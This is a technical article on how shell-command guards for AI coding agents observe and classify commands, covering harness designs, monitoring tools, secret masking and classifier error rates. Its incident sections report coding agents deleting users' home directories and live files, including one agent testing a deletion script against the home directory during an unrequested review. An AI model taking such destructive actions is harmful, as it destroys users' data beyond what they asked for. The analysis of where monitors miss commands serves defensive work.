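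When a persistent shell reads commands from a pipe, input can also reach the wrong program by accident. Programs the shell starts normally share its pipe, so one that reads its input can consume the next command the harness sends, much as sudo's input logging consumed the rest of a script. The shell then never receives a command that the guard approved.

### Questions, background jobs and subagents

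Most harnesses try to keep programs from prompting for input. OpenDev answers some prompts in advance and relies on its time limit for the rest. On Windows, Claude Code's PowerShell tool sends an end-of-file signal to a program that is waiting for input, so the program doesn't hang. An April 2026 version of *terminal_tool.rs*, a source file from the code editor Zed, decides on permission once for each command, from its text, before opening a new pseudo-terminal to run it. Its instructions warn the model that a command may wait for the user's input and recommend options that avoid this, such as `git --no-pager diff`. They also tell the model to write out values instead of using shell variables. If the model does so, the text the guard checks is closer to what will run.

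Aider, another open-source agent, has the user answer prompts from the commands it runs. It starts an interactive shell in a pseudo-terminal and connects it to the user's own terminal, according to *Command Execution*, OpenOxide's notes on Aider's source code. This is also the safest way to handle passwords, because a password that the agent types passes through the model and probably its logs.

A background job can keep running long after its command was approved. When a Claude Code command reaches its time limit, two minutes by default, the harness moves it to the background instead of stopping it, unless the command begins with `sleep`. A background command started from the main conversation can continue after the agent gives its final answer. In unattended sessions, such a command stops after 30 minutes unless the agent requests a different limit, which by default can be at most two hours.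 In a session at the user's own terminal, background commands have no such time limit.

Some background jobs also run new code without a new command. A watch build, for example, rebuilds the project whenever a file changes. If the agent changes a file with its editing tool, the build processes the new version, but there is no new shell command for a guard to check. Approving the original command therefore means approving every later rebuild, unless the guard's owner also checks edits.

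The main agent can start additional agents, called subagents, for parts of a task, and these issue their own shell commands. Claude Code doesn't ask for permission to start a subagent, but it checks each of the subagent's tool calls against the user's rules. If a background subagent needs approval for a call, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name, and the user can refuse that call without stopping the subagent. The main agent receives only the final result, so a reviewer who reads only the main conversation will miss the commands the subagent ran.

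OpenDev's subagents use the same approval system as its main agent and can run in parallel. The harness records each approval decision with the command, the matching rule and the time, but it doesn't save the subagents' conversations. After an accident, an investigator could identify the command that the system approved but might not find out why the subagent issued it.

### What a guard can read in each arrangement

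The table shows how much of an agent's command reaches each observation point. In every arrangement, a guard at process start observes only the programs that start on the local machine and their arguments.

| Arrangement | Tool call | Bytes sent to the terminal | Bytes written back | Hook inside the shell | Process start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh shell, output on pipes | Full command, before any preparation by the harness | Nothing; no terminal | Nothing; program output only | Nothing, unless a startup file installs the hook | Part |
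| Persistent shell on a pipe | Full text, without the directory and variables it depends on | Nothing; no terminal | Nothing; program output only | Full, if the harness installs the hook | Part |
| Pseudo-terminal with later input | Full first command; later input only if the guard checks that tool too | Later input only | Later input, if something echoes it | First command at most | Part |
| Editor's visible terminal | Full command as the model wrote it, without additions by the harness or the user | Full for commands the harness sends; part for lines the user edits | Full, if the guard reconstructs the screen | Full, including additions; nothing typed into a running program | Part |

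## Printed text that looks like a command

The text of a line in a terminal doesn't by itself show whether the line is a command, a program's output or a message from the agent. The same line can delete a folder if a shell runs it but has no effect if a program only prints it.

### One deletion command in four forms

The command `rm -rf dist` deletes the folder `dist`, where a project might keep its finished build. When it appears on the screen during an agent's session, it could be any of four kinds of text.

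| Kind of text | How it might appear | State of the folder |
|---|---|---|
| A command about to run | The agent's program displays `rm -rf dist` and asks the user to approve it | Still there |
| The echo of a command | `$ rm -rf dist` at a shell prompt | Probably gone, if someone has pressed Enter |
| A command named in output | `rm -rf dist` in a README, a build log or the trace of a script | Depends on what printed the line |
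| The agent's description of its plan | "I'll run `rm -rf dist` first to clear the old build." | Still there, and the agent may never delete it |

Program output is the hardest of these to interpret. The README of xterm-pty, a library that provides a pseudo-terminal inside a web page, has a build instruction with `rm -rf` in it. If an agent prints that file, the deletion command appears on the screen but nothing is deleted. In a build log, the same text can be a record of a real deletion. The build tool `make` normally prints each command just before running it, but with the option `-n` it prints the commands without running them. When someone runs a script with `bash -x`, bash prints each command with a plus sign in front and then executes it, so `+ rm -rf dist` means that bash is about to delete the `dist` folder.

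A guard that treats every match as a command raises false alarms on the README and on plans that the agent drops. If the user asks for a safety review and the agent searches the project's scripts for `rm -rf`, every search result raises a false alarm. Requiring a shell prompt before the match would remove many of these alarms, but not all, because READMEs often print a dollar sign before their examples. It would also miss the lines that `make` and `bash -x` print for real deletions.

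Both rules miss a deletion if its command is never printed. An agent might write "I'll clear out the old build" and run `npm run clean`, and the project's clean-up program might then delete `dist` without printing anything. Even `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds.

### The AgentGuard wrapper

AgentGuard, an open-source tool by a developer with the username Osva2023, monitors agents partly through printed text. (It is separate from the research system of the same name, which *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists among methods for checking agents while they run, and from AgentGuard, a Python package meant to keep agents from setting off corporate security alerts.)

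The user types `agentguard claude` instead of `claude`, and the wrapper starts Claude Code inside a pseudo-terminal. It converts lines of raw output into events and compares them with more than 30 built-in rules. However, Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process behind the interface shown in the pseudo-terminal, so the wrapper receives a command's text only if Claude Code displays it. That text may arrive too late for the wrapper to react unless Claude Code stops to ask for approval.

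Osva2023 states these limits in the AgentGuard documentation, which rates command interception for Claude Code as "Partial — catches narrated commands". It lists no interception for Codex or GitHub's Copilot CLI, and describes interception in general as "best-effort and agent-dependent". These limits are a better guide than the documentation's claim elsewhere that AgentGuard classifies every shell command before it executes, because the wrapper cannot classify text it never receives.

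By default, when AgentGuard rates an event as critical, it denies the action, ends the session and restores the files from a snapshot taken at the start of the session. The documentation gives `rm -rf dist/` as its example of a critical command. Osva2023 does not explain how the wrapper would distinguish that command from the same line in a README. If the wrapper confused them, the false alarm would end the session and might undo useful edits the agent had made. An audit-only mode logs incidents without blocking anything, so a new user can count the false alarms before turning enforcement on.

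AgentGuard also looks for combinations of events. One rule responds when a program writes a file of secrets and a network request follows within 30 seconds. The wrapper doesn't monitor network connections in the operating system, so it has to infer the request from the text on the screen and can't detect a program that connects silently. Another rule responds to three or more file deletions within 20 seconds. The evidence for this rule is better because the wrapper also watches the file system, where a file's deletion appears only once, however many times its name is printed.

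The documentation describes this file watcher, combined with a review of changed files after the session, as the most reliable defence for all three agents. The watcher detects changes made without a shell command, such as when Claude Code writes files directly in its non-interactive `--print` mode. In the review, the user sees the changes to each sensitive file and can keep them or roll them back.

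The watcher reports a change only after it has happened, and only in the folders it covers. It cannot detect changes to a database or a cloud service. Recovery depends on git, and AgentGuard takes no snapshot if the folder is not a git repository or has no uncommitted changes when the session starts. It makes the snapshot with `git stash -u`, which leaves out files that git ignores. Most projects ignore `dist`, so the stash would not contain the folder in the example, although the user could normally rebuild it.

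Osva2023 reports that all 338 of the project's tests pass. This self-reported result shows that the code handles prepared cases as its developer expects, but the documentation gives no error rate for real sessions. Most testing has been with Claude Code. The plans include an optional Linux component that would use kernel data to detect "silent commands".

### Shell integration markers

A terminal is only a device for input and output, according to a reply in *How do I know if the terminal is running a command?*, a discussion about xterm.js, the component VS Code uses to display its terminal. A terminal doesn't need to track commands, so anyone who wants to know which processes start has to hook into the shell's command evaluation.

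Shell integration markers travel in the same stream as the visible text, and the terminal acts on them instead of displaying them. Colour codes travel in that stream too. fasterthanli.me's *A terminal case of Linux* demonstrates this by saving coloured output to a file and finding the codes among the file's bytes.

VS Code's *Terminal Shell Integration* documents five markers that divide a session into commands and output. In the ideal case, they arrive in this order:

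| Marker | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `OSC 633 ; A` | The prompt starts |
| `OSC 633 ; B` | The prompt ends, and the user's input begins |
| `OSC 633 ; E` | The exact command line, as the shell interpreted it |
| `OSC 633 ; C` | The command is about to run |
| `OSC 633 ; D` | The command has finished, with an optional exit code |

Four of the markers have equivalents in an older set that came from the terminal Final Term and uses the number 133. VS Code added the E marker, which carries the command. The shell has to encode semicolons, line breaks and some other characters in the command, so a guard must decode it before comparing it with rules.

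If a user enters `cat README.md`, the E marker contains exactly that command, and the contents of the README appear between the C and D markers. A guard that follows the markers will treat a deletion command in the README as output. If the user runs `rm -rf dist`, the deletion command appears in the E marker, where the guard should look for it.

The markers are less helpful with a traced script. When `bash -x clean.sh` runs, the line `+ rm -rf dist` also falls between C and D, so a guard that ignores all output misses a real deletion. The same happens when the user starts an agent at the prompt, because everything printed until the agent exits is marked as the output of one command, `claude`. Markers would therefore do little for a wrapper like AgentGuard. They work best in the editor's visible terminal, where the harness enters each command at a prompt.

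Claude Code can send its own marker to terminals that support it. According to Claude Code's *terminal config*, the terminal can then show whether a session is working, waiting for the user or done. This could help a guard notice that an agent has stopped for approval, but none of the three states identifies a command.

A guard that only reads markers also cannot stop a command, because the shell prints E and C and carries on without waiting for a reply.

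### How far a reported command line can be trusted

Some shells send no E marker. VS Code may then read the command from the screen, using the other markers to locate it, or turn command detection off if the result would be unreliable. According to its reference for extension developers, VS Code gives each command line a confidence level. Confidence is high if the shell reported the line explicitly or an extension started the command through VS Code's own interface. It is medium for a single line read from the screen between markers. It is low if the command covers several lines, starts in the leftmost column or lacks the markers around it. The recorded command line may become more accurate after the command ends, so an extension that logs commands should check it again then.

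Any program that can print to the terminal can also print a marker, even by accident. For example, if a user prints a saved recording of an earlier session, it may contain that session's markers, and the terminal could treat an old command as a new one.

The E marker has an optional nonce, a random value for one terminal session, to prevent this kind of confusion. VS Code passes the nonce to the shell in an environment variable. The integration script should store it and remove the variable, so that programs started later don't inherit it, and then include the nonce in each E marker. A marker from an old recording would have a different nonce or none, so VS Code would not trust it.

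A correct nonce verifies that the command line came from the integration script, but it does not show whether the command is safe or who wanted it to run. VS Code uses the nonce mainly to decide whether it can rerun a command without first asking the user to confirm the text. It marks a command line as trusted only if the shell reported it explicitly and the nonce matched. The other four markers have no field for a nonce, so the nonce does not authenticate the boundaries between commands and output.

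VS Code also rates shell integration for the terminal as a whole:

- **None:** no shell integration is active.
- **Basic:** integration is active, but some functions may be missing. VS Code might know where a command ran without knowing its exit code.
- **Rich:** command detection works as intended, with all five markers in the expected places.

The user can check the rating by hovering over the terminal's tab. A guard that relies on markers should record the rating with each command, because an empty log means little if the rating was "none".

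### Where automatic installation fails

VS Code normally installs its integration script by adding arguments or environment variables when it starts a shell. VS Code supports bash, fish, zsh and PowerShell on Linux and macOS, and Git Bash and PowerShell on Windows. *Shell integration* describes a similar method in which the kitty terminal injects code into the shells it supports.

Automatic installation can fail even with a supported shell. According to VS Code's documentation, users may need to install the script manually for shells started inside other shells, ordinary `ssh` sessions and complex shell configurations. Some old versions of fish ignore the variable that VS Code uses to load the script. In bash, an unusual `PROMPT_COMMAND`, the setting that runs code before each prompt, can prevent installation. Some shell plugins turn the integration off on purpose. On Windows, the user's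 security policy must allow PowerShell scripts.

Even after installation, the Windows pseudo-terminal can move markers away from the text they belong to, because it processes the screen contents before passing them on. VS Code tries to correct the markers' positions, typically after a command has run. A guard that takes the text between two misplaced markers could record part of the output as a command or lose part of the command.

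Coding agents may bypass the integrated terminal. The help page *Terminal Quick Fixes* for Cline, another coding agent that runs in VS Code, recommends background execution as the first fix for most terminal problems. A guard that depends on the terminal's markers then receives none, as with Roo Code's recommended setting.

### Masking secrets before the model reads them

Output monitoring is more useful when the output itself matters. VS Code, for example, scans output for common errors and suggests a fix. If a program cannot start because another process is using its network port, the editor offers to stop that process and run the command again. A wrong match does little harm because the user decides whether to accept the suggestion.

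Masking secrets is a more important use of output filtering. Suppose an agent prints a configuration file to check one setting, and the file also contains a database password. Without a filter, the harness sends the password to the model with the rest of the output. A filter between the program and the model can replace the password with a placeholder, though it reads the output too late to stop the command.

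Vallum, an open-source tool that checks agents' commands and their output, has a filter of this kind. It captures a command's normal output and error messages in the order they arrive, removes colour and cursor codes, and may then shorten longer output. According to the documentation for an earlier release, the security stages always run, even when the output is too short to need shortening. They look for known access-key formats and for random-looking strings that could be credentials. A separate option replaces personal details, such as phone numbers and bank account numbers, with consistent pseudonyms, so the model can still link lines about the same account.

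Vallum screens output for secrets and for planted instructions to the model. Vallum's makers report that, in their own labelled test collection, it found every secret in a format they had already listed and 85.8 per cent of the planted instructions. They describe the filtering as best-effort and based on patterns. The hook for Claude Code filters output, but the hooks for Cursor, Gemini CLI and Codex only check commands.

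Warp's *Secret Redaction* documents a similar feature in Warp, a terminal with built-in AI functions. The feature masks text that matches the user's patterns before Warp sends anything to its servers or to a model provider. It is off by default and does not apply when users share a session. Patterns are case-sensitive by default, so `password` does not match `Password`.

Warp's recommended patterns show both kinds of error. The pattern for OpenAI keys requires `sk-` followed by 48 letters or digits, so it would miss a key that begins with `sk-proj-`, as in one of AgentGuard's examples, because of the second hyphen. The pattern for IP addresses also matches `127.0.0.1`, the standard address a computer uses for itself. Masking that address protects nothing and may remove a detail the agent needs for debugging.

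Masking limits what the model receives, but the program that printed the secret still has it and can send it elsewhere. Vallum can also keep a local log of the raw, unmasked output if the user turns this on. If the agent rewrites a whole configuration file from the masked version it read, it may save the placeholder where the password used to be. An editing tool that replaces only the setting being changed avoids this.

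## What a command's text says about its effect

A guard at the tool call receives the agent's exact command but must predict its effect. Text-level guards use five methods for this, ranging from searching for fixed strings to using a language model. All five are limited because part of a command's effect depends on the computer's state when the shell runs it.

### Five ways to read one command

An agent that is rebuilding a website might request this line:

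`cd web && rm -rf "$OUT"/* && npm run build > build.log`

A single command line can enter the folder `web`, delete the contents of the folder named in the variable `OUT`, run the project's build script, and save the script's output in `build.log`. Lines like this are routine in web projects. If `OUT` holds `dist`, the command replaces the old build with a new one.

The simplest method is to search the line for strings or patterns, as OpenDev does with its fixed list of dangerous commands. A pattern for `rm -rf` matches the example, but it also matches `grep "rm -rf" notes.md`, which only searches a file for those characters. A narrower pattern for `rm -rf ~`, meant to protect the home directory, would raise fewer false alarms, but it matches only when the tilde comes directly after the options. It would not have matched the command that deleted a Mac user's files in December 2025, which listed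 three project folders before the tilde.

A guard can instead split the line into commands and words, as ShellMon does, and check the word that names the program in each command against a list. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, an open framework for building coding agents, state an allow rule of this kind formally. If *c* is the command line, head(*c*) its leading word and *W* the list of permitted words, the line runs without a prompt if and only if

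- head(*c*) ∈ *W*, where *c* is a single command;
- head(*c*ᵢ) ∈ *W* for every *i* from 1 to *p*, where *c* joins the commands *c*₁ to *c*ₚ.

The leading words in the example are `cd`, `rm` and `npm`. If any of them is missing from the list, the whole line needs approval, so an unpermitted `rm` can't run without approval just because it follows a permitted `cd`.

The rule checks only the command's first word, so permission for `rm` covers deleting the whole home directory as well as a single temporary file. The rule also doesn't check the value of `OUT`, the contents of the build script, or the `>` that overwrites `build.log`. A user can make an approval permanent for the project, so approving `rm` for one clean-up can allow every later `rm` command there.

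When a line's first word is not on the allowlist, Sema Code has a language model look for signs of injected commands before it asks the user. Wang and colleagues describe lines that the list allows as skipping this check. They acknowledge that the check will miss injected commands whenever the model does, but they don't measure how often this happens because their evaluation tests whether one engine can serve different products.

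The third method parses the line into a syntax tree, a structure that shows which parts belong together. In the example, the tree contains three commands, and each runs only if the one before it succeeded. If `web` doesn't exist, nothing gets deleted. If the agent had written a semicolon instead of the first `&&`, the deletion would still run, in whatever folder the shell was in. BestHub, a site for software developers, lists failed `cd` commands as a cause of accidental deletion.

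A syntax tree also helps a guard distinguish a command from text that merely mentions one. Martech Zone's *Destructive Command Guard* describes an open-source hook by Jeffrey Emanuel that allows `grep "rm -rf"` and blocks `rm -rf /`. The hook also extracts short programs contained in commands. For example, it parses the code after `python -c` as Python, so it can find `shutil.rmtree('./src')`, which deletes a folder without using `rm`.

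By default, Destructive Command Guard allows a command that it can't parse or can't finish checking in time. A stricter setting blocks the command instead. The default keeps faults in the guard from interrupting work, but the destructive commands it misses are likely to be concentrated among the longest and most complicated ones, which are also the hardest for a person to check.

### Models of utilities and language models

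A guard needs a model of each utility, because parsing alone doesn't show what a program does with its arguments. For `rm`, the model has to record that `-r` includes subfolders, `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts, and the remaining words are paths to delete. For `cp`, it has to record that the last path is normally a destination where existing files may be overwritten.

Sailthru's *Leash* documents a guard with models for a few utilities. It blocks `rm`, `mv`, `cp` and `chmod` when they would act outside the working directory. The guard follows symbolic links (file-system entries that point to another file or folder) before deciding whether a path is inside that directory, so it checks the disk as well as the command's text.

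sh-guard covers more utilities, with 157 rules for commands and 52 for paths. Another 16 rules track data as it passes from one command to the next. It combines the results into a risk score from 0 to 100. Reading a project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, scores 5. The same read scores 90 when the command sends the contents to an outside server. A list of permitted leading words would treat both programs separately and miss the connection.

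Reading the file scores low because the data stays on the machine when a person runs the command at a terminal. But the output of an agent's command normally goes to the model, so a guard designed for agents should score the read higher unless a filter masks the secrets first.

sh-guard's scale also puts recursive deletions in the critical range, which it blocks by default. If it applies that category literally, it will stop the website example even when `OUT` holds `dist`. The owner can then add an exception, at the price of allowing the same text when `OUT` holds something else.

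A utility model also has to be updated as the software it describes changes. In *Why systemd‑tmpfiles --purge Can Erase Your Home Directory*, Liangxu Linux describes a user who ran `systemd-tmpfiles --purge` to clean `/var/tmp`. The command deleted files in `/home`, although its text contained neither `rm` nor `/home`. The incident led to clearer documentation and a proposed safeguard in the program. A guard that had no entry for `systemd-tmpfiles`, or whose entry repeated the unclear documentation, would have missed the danger.

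The fifth method is to give the command to a language model. Some classifiers also receive the user's messages, which raises separate questions about permission. In the website example, a capable model can infer that the agent is making a clean build, that `OUT` probably names a build folder, and that an empty `OUT` would be disastrous. It can explain this to the user without a hand-written rule for each utility. But the model can only guess the value of `OUT`, and the command looks harmless because the most likely value is harmless.

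aegish, a prototype Linux shell, combines this method with fixed checks. It first blocks known destructive patterns, then asks a language model to allow the command, warn the user or block it. If the command names a script file, aegish adds the file's contents to the model's prompt. The model can then judge the program that will run as well as the words that start it.

### What the shell settles at run time

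After bash parses a line, it rewrites the words of each command just before running it. In outline, it replaces a leading tilde with the home directory, fills in variables and the output of embedded commands, then splits unquoted results at spaces and replaces wildcards with matching file names. The command's effect can also depend on the shell's settings or on what is on the disk.

| In the text | What determines its meaning |
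|---|---|
| `$OUT` | The variable's value when the shell reaches that command |
| `~` | Normally the value of the variable `HOME` |
| `*` | The names of the files that exist at that moment |
| `rm` | Any alias or function with that name, otherwise the first matching program in the search path |
| `dist` | The shell's current directory, and whether `dist` is a link |
| `npm run build` | The `build` entry in the project's `package.json`, and the files it uses |

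If `OUT` is empty, `"$OUT"/*` becomes `/*`, which Bash expands to the names of the folders at the top of the file system and passes to `rm`. The text at the tool call is the same as in a harmless run. A misspelled variable name can cause this kind of failure. In *How rm -rf Almost Cost Me My System*, Tripathi describes a deployment script that defined `TEMP_DIR`, while its clean-up command used `TMP_DIR`.

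A script can check for empty variables before it deletes anything. Packt's *Cleaning up after a script* recommends checking that the variable has a value and then deleting only files the script created. BestHub recommends a shorter Bash form, `"${OUT:?}"/*`, which makes the shell report an error and not run the command if `OUT` is unset or empty. The option `set -u` is weaker because it detects unset variables but not empty ones. A guard that parses commands could require the `:?` form for variables in every recursive deletion, leaving the check to the shell, which has the value. The `:?` form doesn't help if the variable holds the wrong folder.

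Symbolic links can also make a path's text misleading. Suppose `dist` is a symbolic link to `/srv/site`, where the live website is stored. On Linux, `rm -rf dist` removes only the link, but `rm -rf dist/*` deletes the live files because the shell expands `*` through the link. A guard that judges the path by its spelling will place both deletions inside the project. Leash resolves links, which is better, but the result holds only at the moment of the check, and an earlier part of the same command may change the link.

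A command that runs a script may contain little more than the script's name. sh-guard's sample configuration allows `npm run build`, giving as its reason that someone has audited the build script. But the rule matches the command's text, so it still applies after the agent edits the script. To limit the approval to the audited version, a guard would have to record a checksum (a short value calculated from a file's contents) for every file the script loads, and ask for approval again when one changes.

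### Deletions with the danger in plain view

The best-known accident of this kind happened in December 2025, when a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. According to a copy of the user's Reddit post, Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three arguments are project folders, and the last is the user's home directory. The post is first-hand but unverified, and the command in it comes from Claude's reading of the log after the accident. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, also quotes that reading.

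Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells the incident to argue for sandboxes for coding agents, which Docker sells. @IT, a Japanese trade publication, dates Docker's account to 1 June 2026. Docker reports that the user lost documents, family photos and stored passwords, and could not recover them. It also prints a request, but only as an example of what developers type, so the wording isn't evidence of what this user asked for.

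Here the danger was visible in the command's text. A guard that splits the command into words and models `rm` would find the home directory among the paths to delete. It wouldn't need the directory's full name, because users almost never want to recursively delete their home directory. Sema Code's rule would have allowed the same command if `rm` was on the list. Walker, another developer, similarly noted that the first half of the command looks fine and that anyone who had already approved `rm` was exposed.

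A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported a similar deletion in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*. The agent was supposed to fix a web demo and instead ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`. macOS protections blocked some of the deletions. This report is also first-hand and unverified. The first command deletes the home directory and the second only lists files, so even a simple pattern for `rm -rf ~` would have matched the dangerous part.

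Before the accident of November 2025, the agent had created a directory named `~`, according to Docker, which cites an issue in Claude Code's public bug tracker. When the agent later tried to remove that directory, it ran `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` started, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

Bash expands `~/backups` to a path in the home directory but leaves `"~/backups"` unchanged, so a script that uses the quoted form can create a folder named `~` in the current directory. *rm rf home* describes a backup script with this mistake. The person who wrote the script noticed the folder and typed `rm -rf ~` by hand, which Bash expanded to the home directory. Either `rm -rf ./~` or `rm -rf "~"` would have removed only the stray folder.

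In the November case, a guard with less information than the agent could have made the better decision. The agent had created a folder named `~` and took the tilde in the command to mean that folder. A guard that had only the command would have treated it as a deletion of the home directory, which is how the shell interpreted it. A language model guard with the recent conversation in its prompt might have classified the command as harmless because the conversation mentioned the folder. A good guard would block the command and suggest quoting the tilde. It could also warn when an agent first creates a path that begins with a literal tilde.

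Other published reports omit the detail needed to judge whether the command's text showed its effect. Docker describes a deletion in October 2025 that started at the root of an Ubuntu system and removed every file the user owned. Mike Wolak, the developer who reported it, had not turned off Claude Code's permission checks. Docker blames those checks for failing to detect how the command would expand, but it doesn't print the command. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) lists a loss of about 50 GB and 1,500 files in April 2026, again without the arguments to `rm`. To make such accidents useful for testing guards, a log should keep both the original command and the arguments the program received.

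### Deletions with the danger in a variable or on the disk

On 26 August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot described in *Bad news* how an agent destroyed his development environment (Guillemot, 2026). He reports that he had asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, the standard folder for temporary files. During a review he hadn't requested, a safety classifier moved the work to another model, Opus 4.8, which found that a link in `/tmp` could lead a deletion to files elsewhere. Opus 4.8 wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, then tested it by trying to delete the home directory, and the script's safeguard failed.

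Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains the failure differently. According to the article, the test correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step then deleted it because both used the same variable name. Guillemot's thread doesn't mention the variable. He recovered much of the data from git, session logs and other copies.

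Neither account prints the command that the harness received, so it's unclear what a guard at the tool call could have read. If the command ran a script file, its text may have contained only the file's name. A guard that opened the file would have found different evidence under the two accounts. In Guillemot's version, it would have found a deletion aimed at the home directory, and it should have refused the command even though the agent expected the deletion to fail.

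In the version from Tom's Hardware, the destructive command could have been simply `rm -rf "$target"`. A script might first set `target` to a scratch folder, later set it to the home directory for the test, and end with that command as clean-up. Read alone, the command looks correct. A guard would have to trace every assignment to know which folder `target` holds when the command runs. This is feasible for a short script but becomes unreliable with loops, functions and values read from files. The `:?` form would not have helped, because the variable had a value. A safer test would use a dummy folder in place of the home directory.

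Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described related accidents in July 2026, saying that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in a handful of reported cases (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change `HOME` to point to a temporary directory, but deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but one possible explanation is that the harness started a fresh shell for each tool call. If an agent sets `HOME` to a temporary folder in one call and runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the next, the new value is lost between calls and the second command targets the real home directory. A guard that tracked the earlier command but didn't account for the fresh shell might classify the deletion as safe. In this case, a rule against recursive deletion of `$HOME` would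 be more reliable than trying to work out its value.

The accident of September 2026 involved a Windows project for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer's Reddit post has since been deleted, so the published accounts rely on an unverified report. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, Claude Code had to make eleven repairs on copies of the files. Ten went well, but for the last it had to rebuild a "mirror", a separate copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that point to another folder on the same computer), and these pointed to the developer's live files.

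Claude Code wrote its own script to clear the old mirror. The script followed the junctions and removed 55,550 files in less than two minutes. Of these, 7,332 were in the mirror and the other 48,218 were live files. The deletion also destroyed the stored file contents in the project's Git repository, so Git still had a list of file names but could no longer restore the files.

The script contained a safeguard, but accounts differ on why it failed. According to Volny's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, the Python script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but a Windows junction is not a symbolic link. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* attributes the loss to a check that protected folders at the level of the junctions but not those nested below them.

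Under either explanation, a command that started this script would not have revealed the danger. A reviewer who read the script would have found a check for links and could have been falsely reassured by it. If Volny's explanation is right, a guard needed two further facts: that Python tests for symbolic links and for junctions with different functions, and that this mirror was full of junctions. Anyone who knows Python well could have supplied the first fact, but learning the second required checking the disk, where a search for junctions before the deletion would have found all 614.

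### Measured error rates

Makers of command classifiers publish speed more often than accuracy. sh-guard has 331 rules and a claimed time of about half a millisecond for a full analysis, but no published false-positive or false-negative rate. Martech Zone likewise reports only timings for Destructive Command Guard. By contrast, aegish's developers tested nine language models on 676 harmful commands and 496 harmless ones.

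The harmful commands came from GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse to bypass local security restrictions. The models had to block each harmful command. The developers counted a warning as a miss, reasoning that an attacker would accept it.

| Model | Harmful commands not blocked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% |
| Llama Primus | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.1% |
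| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.7% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 21.4% |

Larger models did not do better. Opus cost 11.5 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and missed more, partly because of how misses were scored. Opus and Sonnet sometimes returned an empty answer because a safety filter had reacted to the command, and the developers counted this as a miss. If those cases counted as detections, the miss rates would fall to 4.9 per cent for Opus and 2.8 per cent for Sonnet. Of Foundation-Sec-8B's 145 misses, 128 were warnings, which might well stop an accident if the user reads them.

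Detection rates were also lower in some categories than overall. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.1 detected only about 30 per cent of the harmful commands in one small category, where an ordinary utility runs another command. Like a guard with hand-written rules, a model needs detailed knowledge of the utility to judge these commands correctly.

False-positive rates on the harmless commands ranged from zero to 3.2 per cent. Even with no errors in 496 commands, the true rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, or six commands mistakenly blocked in every thousand. The developers also counted a warning on a harmless command as correct. Since a warning in aegish stops the command until the user confirms it, the rates don't measure how often the guard would interrupt normal work.

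The selection of harmless commands probably made this part of the test easier. The developers reduced a public collection of 840 commands to 290, partly by removing those that aegish's own rules would block, and added 206 written by a language model. An agent's real work includes many borderline commands, such as recursively deleting build folders, and the filtering may have removed some of them.

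The test also covers deliberate misuse by a person at a shell, not mistakes by coding agents. The developers left out four of the twelve GTFOBins categories because their danger depends on circumstances outside the command's text. The published rates therefore describe commands that a reader can in principle judge from the text, and they don't cover accidents like the one with the junctions.

When a command's effect depends on values that its text doesn't show, a better model cannot remove the error. A guard that reads only text has to make the same decision every time it receives `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`. Suppose an agent runs this command 500 times and `OUT` is empty once. Allowing the command permits the one run that becomes `rm -rf /*`, while blocking it stops 499 routine clean-ups. The guard can separate the two cases only if it obtains the value of `OUT` or has the shell check it.

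## Which interventions a text-level guard can enforce

When a guard recognises a dangerous command, it may be able to stop the command every time, it may sometimes fail to stop it, or it may only be able to report it afterwards. The outcome depends on where the guard reads the command and what happens when the guard itself fails.

### Eight interventions

| Intervention | What the guard does |
|---|---|
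| Log | Records the command for later review |
| Warn | Alerts the user or the agent to a risk but lets the command continue |
| Ask | Holds the command until a person approves or rejects it |
| Refuse | Prevents the command from starting |
| Rewrite | Replaces the command with another version before it starts |
| Interrupt | Stops a command that is already running |
| End the session | Stops the agent, so that it issues no further commands |
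| Restore | Returns files or data to an earlier state after the damage |

Termaxa, an open-source gate for the shell commands of Claude Code and Cursor, combines several of these interventions. It compares a command with the owner's rules, then allows it, asks the user or refuses it, and logs the attempt. For some commands it also estimates the damage. Its sample preview for deleting a database table called `users` shows that the table has about 50,000 rows and that three other tables refer to it. The row count comes from statistics the database already keeps, which may be out of date. Without a database connection, Termaxa can use only the command's text.

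A refusal stops one command, but the agent may then try to do the same thing with a different one. Termaxa therefore counts destructive attempts by type. By default, it refuses the third attempt to delete files in a session, even if its rules would otherwise only require approval. If approved deletions count too, an agent that needs to do three legitimate clean-ups will have the third refused.

### Five conditions for enforcement

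A guard can enforce its decisions only if all of these premises hold:

1. The guard acts before the command takes effect.
2. Every route to the shell passes through the guard.
3. If the guard fails, the command doesn't run.
4. The command that runs is the one the guard approved.
5. The agent cannot alter the guard.

They resemble the requirements for a reference monitor, a concept from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). A reference monitor checks every attempt by a user or program to access a file or other resource. It has to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

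The requirement to check every access covers the first three premises, because a check that comes late, applies only to some tools or disappears in a crash leaves some accesses unchecked. The fourth premise hardly arises for a reference monitor, which checks the access itself. A text-level guard checks a description of what a shell will do, and that description can differ from what the shell does.

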